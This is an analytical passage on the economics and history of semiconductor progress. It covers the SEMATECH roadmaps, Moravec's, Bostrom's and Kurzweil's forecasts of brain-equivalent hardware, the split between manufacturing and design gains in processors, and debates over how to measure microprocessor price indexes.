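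Neither study measured whether chips improved faster because of SEMATECH. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. The American industry recovered after 1987, but the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competitors, and microprocessors were becoming more important than memory. The clearest evidence of SEMATECH's value is that members kept paying after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

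### The roadmaps and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Besides the chipmaker's own research, a new manufacturing process needs lithography machines, photoresists and wafers, which come from different suppliers and have to be ready at about the same time. A supplier that perfects a photoresist two years before the matching machine exists will wait two years for customers. Chipmakers dealt with this by publishing a joint plan, first for the United States in 1992 and later for the whole world. For each future generation, the plan listed a date and the line widths and other properties that equipment and materials would have to achieve.

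Intel had a particular interest in such a plan. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, the company could keep to the law only if its suppliers did too. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to fix the direction and timing of innovation. The same history reports that Moore used the law from the start to sell chips and beat competitors. In a mailing-list post, Grier (2012) cited the preface of the 1992 roadmap as an account of how the industry adopted Moore's law as its goal.

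By then several writers were treating Moore's law as a cause of progress. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, observed that people increasingly spoke of it as a controlling variable, and that some called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie also discussed it in those terms, and complained that economists and sociologists treated the pattern as natural and studied its effects, while almost nobody had studied its causes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes a middle position, that material limits, consumer demand and public declarations all shape the law. Moore himself came to accept the idea, saying in a remark quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

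The sceptics include Tuomi, who credits the industry's unusual economic and social conditions. A paper in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) warns that using Moore's law to explain events may hide more than it reveals.

The strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy argument can't be right, because density had been rising quickly for three decades before the first roadmap, and Moore didn't think anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Belief and coordination also couldn't overcome physical limits. The same planning process produced the failed clock-speed forecasts, including one of 28.8 GHz, a speed that chips didn't reach.

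A shared plan could affect timing, and the evidence for this is better. SEMATECH adopted a plan in 1992 that emphasised shortening the time between generations, and during the 1990s the industry moved to two-year generations, which Moore attributed to firms trying to get ahead of the trend. If he was right, publishing the schedule quickened the pace by leading firms to beat it. Growing sales also provided more money for factories in those years, and nobody has separated the two effects.

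The last international roadmap came out in 2016. The IEEE, a professional society for engineers, started a successor that works back from the requirements of phones, data centres and other systems to the chips. By then only a few firms were building the most advanced factories, and they could negotiate directly with their main suppliers. New generations of chips kept arriving after the roadmap ended, so by 2016 the industry could keep shrinking features without it. This is weak evidence about whether the industry needed a roadmap in the 1990s, when many more firms had to agree on dates.

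### Memory prices since 2025

Memory making has become concentrated as well. Irwin and Klenow's data included an average of 18 makers for each type of DRAM, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now produce the great majority of the world's supply. DRAM prices began to rise steeply in the second half of 2025. AI data centres were buying large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM dies stacked close to the processor, and makers shifted factory capacity to it from ordinary memory. The resulting shortage continued into 2026.

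An experience curve fitted to past prices would have forecast a fall in price, since makers had produced more memory than ever. The most likely explanation for the rise is that buyers were bidding for limited output, while manufacturing costs hadn't risen much. New factories take years to build, and few other companies can undercut the three main sellers.

Something similar happened after 1986, when the United States pressed Japan's government to get its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimated that for 64K and 256K chips this was equivalent to raising Japanese producers' costs by about 25 per cent, although the factories were no less efficient. Price-performance can therefore get worse for several years while the technology keeps improving, so a forecaster who works only from prices will misjudge both.

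## Forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware by Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom

In the late 1990s, several writers on AI used computing prices to forecast when machines might match the human brain. They estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in computing power until it reached that amount. Their dates depended on their estimate for the brain and on their reasons for expecting the trend to last.

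### From the retina to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

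Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match it. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

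Moravec assumed that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. The best machine in his data, a 1997 personal computer, gave 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 would take an 840,000-fold improvement, or just under 20 doublings.

Moravec wrote that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, which would have put brain-equivalent hardware at about 2017. But in his own data, the best machine of 1990 gave 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, so price-performance had doubled only about every 16 or 17 months since then. At that rate, the hardware would arrive in 2024, which fits his forecast of the 2020s.

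Anders Sandberg, in a comment published with the paper, counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more. At the 1990s rate, this would delay the date by only nine years. Even a large error in the brain estimate therefore shifts the date fairly little if the trend continues, but a lot if it slows.

### Why Moravec expected the trend to last

Moravec called miniaturisation the keynote of progress in computing, from mechanical calculators to chips, but attributed the pace of that progress to economics. In the 1980s microcomputers reached ordinary consumers, the industry became more competitive, and firms that fell behind the usual rate of improvement lost business. He also credited computer-aided design. Cheap workstations replaced engineers' drafting boards, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to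 less than nine months.

He argued that progress would continue because buyers and competitors give firms a reason to build faster machines, so firms move money towards overcoming any obstacle that threatens progress. He added that research laboratories usually have solutions that factories haven't yet needed. He summed up his argument as "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

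As evidence, Moravec cited warnings from the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres. Experienced engineers wrote that this was barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. They also worried that small random differences in the number of impurity atoms would spoil components, and that chips would overheat. The industry responded with shorter-wavelength light, more precise ways of adding impurities, lower voltages and better insulators. According to Moravec, many of these solutions had been sitting in laboratories for years, hardly noticed by engineers busy perfecting existing processes.

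By 1996 there were similar warnings about billion-dollar factories, leaking electrons, crowded wiring and heat. Moravec answered that factories were expensive because the industry had grown large and competitive, and that new kinds of device were on the way to replace existing ones.

The failed warnings are good evidence that specialists can underestimate their own industry, but weaker evidence that every obstacle has a solution. Lowering the voltage, one of the remedies Moravec listed, stopped working in the 2000s, and money and competition couldn't restore the old growth in clock speeds. Moravec correctly predicted that existing techniques would shrink features below 0.1 micrometres. But he expected quantum interference components, which switch using the wave behaviour of electrons, to start taking over within about a decade, and mainstream processors still don't use them.

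### Waiting versus spending

Moravec gave much less weight to how much AI researchers could spend. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation costing $100,000 a year. If computing costs halved every year, they would have brain-scale machines in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest would save one year. Dismissing all but ten would save only six years, and he doubted that so few people could make all the necessary discoveries.

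This conclusion depends on the assumed rate of progress. If price-performance improves only tenfold every 12 years, spending 100 times as much provides the same computing power 24 years sooner.

Moravec's history of AI also shows that budgets matter. He estimated that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Researchers had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations, which cancelled out the improvement in hardware. He thought that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what a person could do, but AI developers proved him wrong in the 2020s.

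### Bostrom's fifteen-year limit

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated when the fastest supercomputers would match the brain's processing power. He took Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second as his lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest machine at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

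Bostrom was more cautious than Moravec about extrapolating the past trend, which he thought had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. Forecasters looking further ahead would have to ask what was physically possible, but from that they would learn only what could happen if people wanted it, and not when it would happen.

He expected silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He didn't expect progress to stop then, because the trend had already survived the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He listed several routes that engineers were already developing:

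- printing finer lines with extreme ultraviolet light, x-rays or electron beams
- adding more layers to each chip and using larger wafers
- designing chips that still work with some faulty parts, which would allow much larger dies
- replacing silicon with materials such as gallium arsenide
- connecting many moderately fast processors, which he thought would suit brain-like computation

Bostrom also tied progress to spending. He noted that designing a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern factory could cost more than $2 billion, and that the industry spent $20–30 billion a year on research and development. These figures had been rising, so progress could slow if funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will". Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil stated such a clear economic condition for the trend to end.

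His dates are in some tension with his caution, because the whole 2015–2024 range falls after 2012, the point beyond which he thought the past trend could no longer support a forecast. In his conclusion he wrote that there was no direct reason to expect the trend to fail after fifteen years, which is a much weaker basis than he had for the lower bound.

Silicon lasted past 2007, the date he gave. Chipmakers did adopt larger wafers, extreme ultraviolet light and parallel processors, but gallium arsenide did not replace silicon in mainstream processors.

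### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the trend independent of silicon altogether. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and he expected computing to keep improving exponentially afterwards. His argument has three premises:

1. Each stage of a technology provides better tools for creating the next, so progress speeds up.
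2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
3. Any one method eventually runs out, and a new method then replaces it.

Kurzweil supported the argument with a chart of instructions per second per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023.

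The third premise matters most, because the forecast relies on it to extend the trend past the end of Moore's law. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil explained that the pressure to find a new method grows as the limits of the old one become apparent. Transistors arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why new technologies would improve at the same rate as old ones. Economists consider it dangerous to forecast a series from its own past while the process behind it is changing. The objection is strong because pressure to replace a technology makes people search harder but can't guarantee that they will find a replacement in time. The five technologies also provide only four changeovers as evidence.

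### Was the trend ever regular?

Tuomi challenged the data behind such forecasts in 2002. He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors and found that they doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Intel's MIPS ratings grew only about tenfold in the first ten years, then stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982.

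Kurzweil had already answered the point about transistors in his essay. He preferred to measure speed per dollar because it also captures improvements in processor design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. But Tuomi also examined prices, which bear directly on Kurzweil's claim. He used studies that adjust computer prices for quality, so that a better machine at the same price counts as a price cut. In one study, desktop prices fell by 41 per cent a year from 1994 to 1999, while in another, by the economist Ariel Pakes, they fell by only 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000.

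Tuomi concluded that prices had halved every 24 months in the first study and every 53 months in the second, both much slower than the popular figure of 18 months. These conversions are wrong, and match the result of treating each annual fall as a rise of the same percentage. A price that falls by 41 per cent a year is down to 35 per cent of its starting level after two years, so it halves in about 16 months. The first study therefore supports the popular claim for those five years. The correct figure for the second is about 45 months.

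The next table applies these rates to Moravec's target, starting from 119 MIPS per $1,000 in 1997.

| Rate | Doubling time | Year of 100 million MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's statement about the late 1990s | 12 months | 2017 |
| Desktop prices, 1994–99 | 16 months | 2023 |
| Best machines in Moravec's data, 1990–97 | 16.5 months | 2024 |
| Pakes's estimate, 1995–2000 | 45 months | 2070 |

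The two price studies cover nearly the same years, but the forecasts they imply differ by almost half a century. Much of that difference comes from how economists adjust prices for quality, and Tuomi was right that nobody had settled how to do this.

He also explained the industry's long run of growth differently. Each time chipmakers ran short of customers, he argued, others developed a new market that rescued them. His examples were digital clocks and calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s. If he was right, the trend depends on people finding new uses for chips, and neither a supply of laboratory solutions nor a succession of technologies can ensure that they will.

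Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth had been accelerating. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, including speed per dollar. Five of the series went back to the nineteenth century. At each date they kept only technologies that had set a new record, then fitted a curve whose doubling time could shrink, stay constant or lengthen. The doubling time shrank in all six series, and they could reject a constant doubling time.

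Curves of this kind can't continue forever. If the doubling time starts at three years and shrinks by 0.07 years each year, it reaches zero after about 43 years, when performance would have to be infinite. The estimated dates of such a breakdown were too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They scored each curve on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Compared with the shrinking-doubling-time curve, the joined pair scored better in five of the six series and Kurzweil's curve scored worse in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, and they warned that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

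The choice matters for the forecasts because a joined pair of exponentials means growth sped up once and then stayed at a constant rate. The economist William Nordhaus reached a similar view in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, finding a major break around the Second World War. Moravec's date requires only that the faster rate continue, while Kurzweil's forecast requires growth to keep accelerating, which the tests don't establish.

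### The forecasts against the record

Bostrom's supercomputer forecasts did well. In a 2005 postscript he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, exceeding his lower bound within the range of dates he had forecast. Supercomputers passed 10^17 in 2018, also within his range. Much of this growth came from connecting more processors, as he had noted in 2000, so it is weaker evidence of improvement in each chip. His 2000 forecast of a machine with more than 10^15 operations a second in about 2005 was too optimistic, since Blue Gene/L reached only about a quarter of that speed.

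Price-performance did less well. For AI Impacts, Grace (2017) checked graphics chips' theoretical performance and a large collection of benchmark results. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but by these measures a tenfold drop was now taking about twelve years. Annual improvement in performance per dollar had fallen from about 78 per cent to 21 per cent. Grace called the finding tentative because sources disagreed about prices and past trends. Progress in AI chips has since picked up.

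*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) includes a version of Kurzweil's chart extended to 2016 and still describes a double exponential lasting more than a century. This is compatible with a recent slowdown. Over eight years, the two rates that Grace compared would produce gains of 100-fold and about 5-fold, a difference of little more than one power of ten. Scatter in the points can easily hide that difference on a chart covering 15 powers of ten. Century-long charts are therefore poor evidence about the current rate, which a forecaster starting from the latest point needs to know.

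Moravec's target can be roughly checked for 2026. US consumer prices have about doubled since 1997, so his $1,000 is worth about $2,000 now. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched at $999 in January 2025, can perform up to 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second and has 16 gigabytes of memory. The table compares two such cards with an illustrative desktop processor that has 16 cores, runs at 5 GHz and completes four instructions per core in each clock cycle.

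| What about $2,000 buys | Amount | Compared with Moravec's estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processor | 0.32 million MIPS | 300 times too little |
| Two graphics cards, counting each operation as an instruction | 112 million MIPS | about enough |
| Memory on the two cards | 32 gigabytes | 3,000 times too little |

The comparison leaves out the rest of the computer and uses launch prices, though buyers may pay more during the memory shortage. The two speed figures differ by a factor of 350 because they measure different things. Sandberg had warned in 1998 that MIPS depends heavily on the test and the type of machine. Moravec replied that his benchmarks usually agreed within a factor of two, which was reasonable for the general-purpose computers in his data. A graphics card reaches its peak only when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so it suits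 neural networks but would run many ordinary programs badly.

By the same generous count, Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10^16 is still about 180 times too high for this budget, mostly because he thought the brain did more computing. Closing that gap would take nine years if hardware improved tenfold every four years, or 27 years at the slower rate that Grace found.

Memory fell much further behind. Moravec thought that computers had always come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and that the brain's 100 million megabytes fitted the same rule. Bostrom used this ratio to argue that forecasters could concentrate on speed. Graphics cards have far less memory for their speed, so a machine that matches Moravec's figure for speed can still hold only a tiny fraction of what he thought the brain stores.

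Moravec also discounted specialised parallel hardware. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer already gave 20. Commenting on his paper, the engineer Dan Clemmensen suggested that reprogrammable chips might bring the date forward. Moravec accepted that graphics hardware was a useful exception, but thought such advantages might be fleeting because general-purpose processors caught up. Graphics hardware is the main reason his date in the 2020s looks right on raw speed.

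## Microprocessors since 1985: manufacturing, design and competition

Moravec and Kurzweil extended curves of computing speed, which did not require them to separate gains from better manufacturing and gains from better design. In memory chips, two manufacturing improvements, finer lines and larger dies, explain nearly all the growth in capacity after 1975. Processor speed also depends on how designers use the extra transistors. They can use them to finish each instruction sooner, keep more data on the chip or add cores, so two processors from the same factory can differ widely in speed.

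In 2012 Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues at Stanford University tried to measure the two contributions separately. Their paper, *CPU DB*, gives data on 790 processors from 17 makers and uses the Intel 386 of 1985 as its baseline.

### Moving an old design into a new factory

Danowitz and colleagues estimated how fast the 386 would run if it were manufactured in a modern process, though making one and timing it would be the ideal test. Engineers measure a process's speed by how long an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. If that delay is ten times shorter in the new process, the old processor's clock can run about ten times as fast.

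Main memory complicates this because it has sped up only slowly. When a processor needs data that isn't in its cache, a small fast memory on the chip, it has to wait for main memory, and doubling the clock speed doubles the number of cycles lost in each wait. As a rule of thumb, a cache four times as large halves the number of waits, so Danowitz and colleagues gave the old processor four times the cache for each doubling of its clock speed. They could then assume that performance rises in step with clock speed, and they counted the extra area and energy against the old design. For example, a 50 MHz processor with an 8-kilobyte cache, moved to a process with gates 16 times as fast, would run at 800 MHz and need a 2-megabyte cache.

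They ignored wire delays, which Dennard had found do not shrink with the transistors. This makes the old design look a little too fast in the new process and slightly overstates manufacturing's contribution.

They measured performance with the SPEC tests, a standard set of programs that the industry revises every few years. The oldest processors never ran the latest version, so the researchers converted scores using machines that had run two versions. Furman (2021) had to link four versions of the tests in *iLORE*, a later processor database. Any comparison between a 386 and a recent chip includes the errors from several such conversions.

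Danowitz and colleagues found that manufacturing and microarchitecture had contributed nearly equally to gains in processor performance since the 386. Design and software together made processors about 100 times as fast. Danowitz and colleagues also estimated that processors would run at only about 500 MHz if clock speeds had risen no faster than gate speeds. The first 386 ran at 16 MHz, so faster gates account for a gain of about 30-fold. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 3,000-fold. On a log scale, manufacturing supplied 42 per cent of this and design and software 58 per cent. Both inputs are rough, so the result is consistent with a nearly even split.

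### How designers made processors 100 times as fast

Part of the design gain came from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. The 386 had two stages, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. This kind of redesign made clock speeds about six times faster, reaching about 3 GHz instead of 500 MHz.

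The remaining improvement, roughly 17-fold, came from doing more in each clock cycle and from software. Designers built processors that start several instructions at once, run them out of order as their data becomes ready, and guess which instructions will come next. They also enlarged the caches. After 2000 they went back to shorter pipelines with more work in each stage, because very long pipelines waste energy. Even among chips with the same clock speed and cache size, each new design was faster than the last.

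Software's contribution is hard to isolate. One of the SPEC programs, Libquantum, spends most of its time in a single loop, and better compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) raised its score 18-fold on unchanged hardware. The overall integer score is a geometric mean of 12 programs, so this raises it by only 27 per cent. That is small compared with a hundredfold gain, but some recent "single-core" scores also benefit from compilers that automatically spread the work over several cores.

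Designers also saved energy. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. Together these changes should have raised power per unit of area by 16 × 200 ÷ 4², or 200-fold, but it rose only about 32-fold. Danowitz and colleagues compared actual chips with a scaled-up 386 and estimated that techniques such as switching off the clock in idle circuits cut energy use about eightfold. This saving had stopped growing by the time they wrote, which they considered a bad sign for future performance.

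### Crediting the extra transistors

Out-of-order execution and large caches take many transistors, which manufacturing supplied. Processor engineers have a rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, that a core's performance rises with the square root of its complexity, so doubling its transistors should make it about 41 per cent faster. After removing the effect of gate speed, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance rose with transistor count to the power 0.37 and with core area to the power 0.46. They took this as agreement with the rule and a sign that their method worked.

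The same figures provide a test of the even split. The researchers' charts extend to about 1,000 times the 386's transistor count. The table below assumes a core of that size and credits manufacturing with any gain the extra transistors would bring.

| How performance responds to more transistors | Gain from 1,000 times as many | Left for design and software | Their log share of the 3,000-fold gain |
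|---|---|---|---|
| No credit to manufacturing | none | 100-fold | 58% |
| Power of 0.37 (fitted to transistor count) | 13-fold | 7.8-fold | 26% |
| Power of 0.46 (fitted to area) | 24-fold | 4.2-fold | 18% |
| Power of 0.5 (Pollack's rule) | 32-fold | 3.2-fold | 14% |

So design's share falls from more than half to between a seventh and a quarter. That is probably an underestimate. Later processors had both more transistors and better ideas, so the gain that the fitted powers assign to transistors includes some that came from the ideas. The gain also depended on having both the extra transistors and the new designs, so, as in Denning and Lewis's argument about growth, most of it could be attributed to either one.

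The two halves of the split are not independent, which is important for forecasting. The 3,000-fold gain over about 25 years is 38 per cent a year. If gates stopped getting faster and cores stopped getting larger, leaving only the gains in the second-to-last column, performance would grow by only 5 to 9 per cent a year. A forecaster who took the even split to mean that the halves were independent would expect about 20 per cent a year from design alone.

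Besides the power limit, Pollack's rule helps explain the appeal of multicore chips. If a designer divides one large core's transistors equally among four smaller cores, each is half as fast as the original, but together they do twice the work in the same time, provided the software can divide the work among them.

### Moore's cleverness, measured again

In 1975 Moore expected designers to run out of ways to pack components more tightly. That prediction can be tested on processors, which are less regular than memory chips. Danowitz and colleagues report that in the 25 years after the 386, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold while the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold. The number doubled 14 times, or once every 21 months, which is the rate implied by Moore's trends in line width and die size.

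Dies grew from 103 to as much as 296 square millimetres, a factor of 2.9. On a log scale, finer lines account for 86 per cent of the growth in transistor count and larger dies for 11 per cent. That leaves 3 per cent, a factor of 1.4, for cleverness, compared with 42 per cent in Moore's analysis of 1959 to 1975.

A direct measurement is more informative than this remainder. The researchers calculated the area of an average transistor relative to the smallest feature the process can print. From 1985 to 2005 that relative area fell fourfold, as makers added layers of wiring and gave more of the chip to densely packed cache. It then roughly doubled, which the researchers suspected was due to stricter rules for drawing very fine patterns, sturdier circuits and a smaller share of cache. Moore had guessed that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, which is about what processors gained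 before losing half of it.

The loss appears to have continued, based on Intel's figures. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that the company's average area per transistor shrank by 38 per cent with each generation from 2002 to 2012, rather than the 50 per cent expected from finer lines, mainly because the wiring became more complex. After five generations at this rate, a transistor is about three times as large as it would have been if its area had halved each time.

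Moore was therefore broadly right about how many components would fit on a chip. Designers made most of their progress in using those components to make processors faster, which his analysis did not cover.

### Why processor prices fell so fast in the 1990s

The Stanford study measured speed and left out prices. Intel dominated the market for processors in personal computers, so a fall in price could reflect better chips, cheaper manufacturing or a smaller profit.

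Price statisticians commonly use a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product over time. Suppose a chip sells for $800 in January. By December it sells for $200, and a chip four times as fast has taken its place at $800. The price of the leading chip hasn't changed, but the matched-model index has fallen by 75 per cent. The difference between the two measures is an estimate of how much better the new chip is, as judged by what buyers will pay.

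In *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2005) applied this method to Intel's chips from 1993 to 1999, using industry estimates of prices, sales and manufacturing costs. The index fell by an average of 24.4 per cent a quarter, or about two-thirds a year.

| Cause | Effect on the index, points per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | −22.3 | 91% |
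| Shrinking margins | −5.8 | 24% |
| Higher cost per chip | +3.7 | −15% |
| Total | −24.4 | 100% |

Intel's margin over manufacturing cost shrank from 88 per cent of revenue to 73 per cent, with the largest falls when rivals pressed the company in 1995 and 1996 and when Asian economies slumped in 1998. This explains less than a quarter of the fall in the price index, and it can't explain why prices began to fall faster after 1995, since margins shrank at the same rate before and after. The cost estimates leave out research and chip design, so part of each margin paid for developing the next generation of chips.

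The cost column is surprising for an industry known for lowering costs through learning. Intel did cut the cost of existing chips, but the higher cost of new ones outweighed the savings. Its last Pentium I cost less than half as much to make as the first, because engineers redrew the same design in a smaller area. The first Pentium II then cost more than twice as much as the last Pentium I. Aizcorbe points out that learning could not explain the fall in any single chip's price either. A new chip sold for $600 to $1,000, while a mature one cost $50 to $100 to make. Even if poor early yields raised the cost of the first units to $200, the later saving would be a small part of the fall in price. Irwin and Klenow could infer the cost of memory chips from their prices because competition kept the two close together, but that method would fail for Intel.

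"Better chips" is a proximate cause that covers both finer circuit lines and better designs. Flamm's cost estimates help to separate the two. When new processes halve the cost of a transistor every three years, the cost falls by 21 per cent a year, and when they halve it every two years, it falls by 29 per cent. On a log scale, these declines are only about a fifth to a third of the two-thirds annual fall in Intel's prices. Faster transistors, better designs and shrinking margins must account for the rest.

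### Whether prices stalled after 2004

The official US index of microprocessor prices fell by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013. Anyone forecasting from that index would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel's pricing had changed. Within a year of introduction, Intel cut the list price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, of about 60 per cent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and of about 20 per cent of later ones. In the $800 example, if the maker keeps the old chip at $800 and introduces one four times as fast at the same price, the matched-model index records no change, although buyers get four times the speed for their money. Nobody outside Intel could tell whether it had really stopped cutting prices or was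 giving customers discounts that never appeared on the list.

They used a hedonic regression instead, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years, they related the price of each chip to its SPEC score and its year, and used the year term to measure the change in price at constant performance. They included only prices from a chip's first four quarters on the market, when list prices were more likely to be accurate.

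Flamm also ran a hedonic regression, using Intel's list prices, and got nearly the opposite answer. Instead of test scores, it used clock speed, number of cores, cache size, power rating and other features, with a separate term for each family of designs. The next table shows the annual fall in price by each method. Flamm's results cover more and shorter periods, so they are averaged here to roughly match the others.

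| Method | About 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using test scores | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using chip features | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Flamm, using more chip features | 50% | 27% | 7% |

All four agree until 2004, after which the result depends on the measure of quality. Byrne and colleagues note that clock speed dominates the feature-based results. Because clock speed stopped rising in 2004, those regressions imply that chips hardly improved from 2010 to 2013, even though test scores kept going up.

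Flamm replies that a chip's price also depends on what it costs to make, so a regression on speed alone leaves out causes of price. To illustrate the problem, Flamm simulated a market in which each chip's price fell by exactly $10, and such a regression estimated a fall of $75.

If a new family of designs is faster and sells at the old family's price, the separate term for each family in Flamm's regression absorbs the improvement, and the index does not fall. The matched-model index has the same weakness, which may be why the two agree so closely. But Flamm also tested prices from internet retailers, which should be closer to what buyers paid. They fell by 40 per cent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, by 20 per cent a year from 2006 to 2009 and by 16 per cent a year from 2009 to late 2010. The sample is small and weighted towards cheaper chips, but it suggests a real slowdown.

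A cruder estimate, which needs no regressions, divides the change in average price by the change in performance. The average list price of a new Intel desktop chip fell by 11 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013. According to Byrne and colleagues, performance rose by 29 per cent a year after 2004 on a SPEC test that makes good use of several cores. Together, these figures imply that the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31 per cent a year. With Flamm's figure for performance growth, 17 per cent a year on a single-task test of integer programs, the fall is 24 per cent a year. Byrne and colleagues' index falls faster than either estimate because, in their regressions, a chip with twice the performance typically sold for about six times the price, so a gain in performance lowers the index more than proportionally.

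Prices kept falling until at least 2013, but much more slowly than in the late 1990s. Performance growth also slowed. By Flamm's figures, integer performance grew by 58 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 to 34 per cent a year from then to 2004, and 17 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016.

### Rising fixed costs

Later evidence on manufacturing costs is less favourable. Intel introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and expected the next one in about 2017. On Intel's cost forecast, that schedule would have cut the cost per transistor by about 21 per cent a year. The next process arrived in 2019, and if the forecast was otherwise correct, the delay alone reduced the annual fall to about 10 per cent. Intel's published cost history is also unreliable. In 2012 it told investors that cost per transistor had fallen by around 30 per cent a year in the mid-2000s, but in 2015 it gave 12 to 18 per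 cent for the same years.

From about 2012, several chip companies that buy their manufacturing from others complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper, while Intel was still reporting rapid falls in cost. Flamm explains the difference by the rising costs of masks and design. A set of the masks that carry a chip's pattern cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001, and a set for a 14-nanometre chip cost $10 million to $18 million. Flamm also cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014.

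If a design and its masks cost $285 million, the cost per chip is $285 for a million chips and $2.85 for 100 million. Intel probably made 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, and it could sell many different models from one set of masks. A company with a small market would do better to stay with an older process. Market size therefore determines who benefits from finer lines, but neither Moore's decomposition nor the Stanford study includes it as a driver.

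### Whether AMD made Intel innovate faster

AMD was Intel's only serious rival in these years, and together they sold about 95 per cent of PC processors. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, found that Intel would have improved its chips faster without AMD.

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which Intel and AMD choose prices and research spending each quarter. Research sometimes raises the quality of a firm's best chip by one step, and this is easier for a firm that has fallen behind because it can learn from the leader. Buyers already own a computer and decide when to replace it. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters to reproduce average prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, and then ran the model without AMD.

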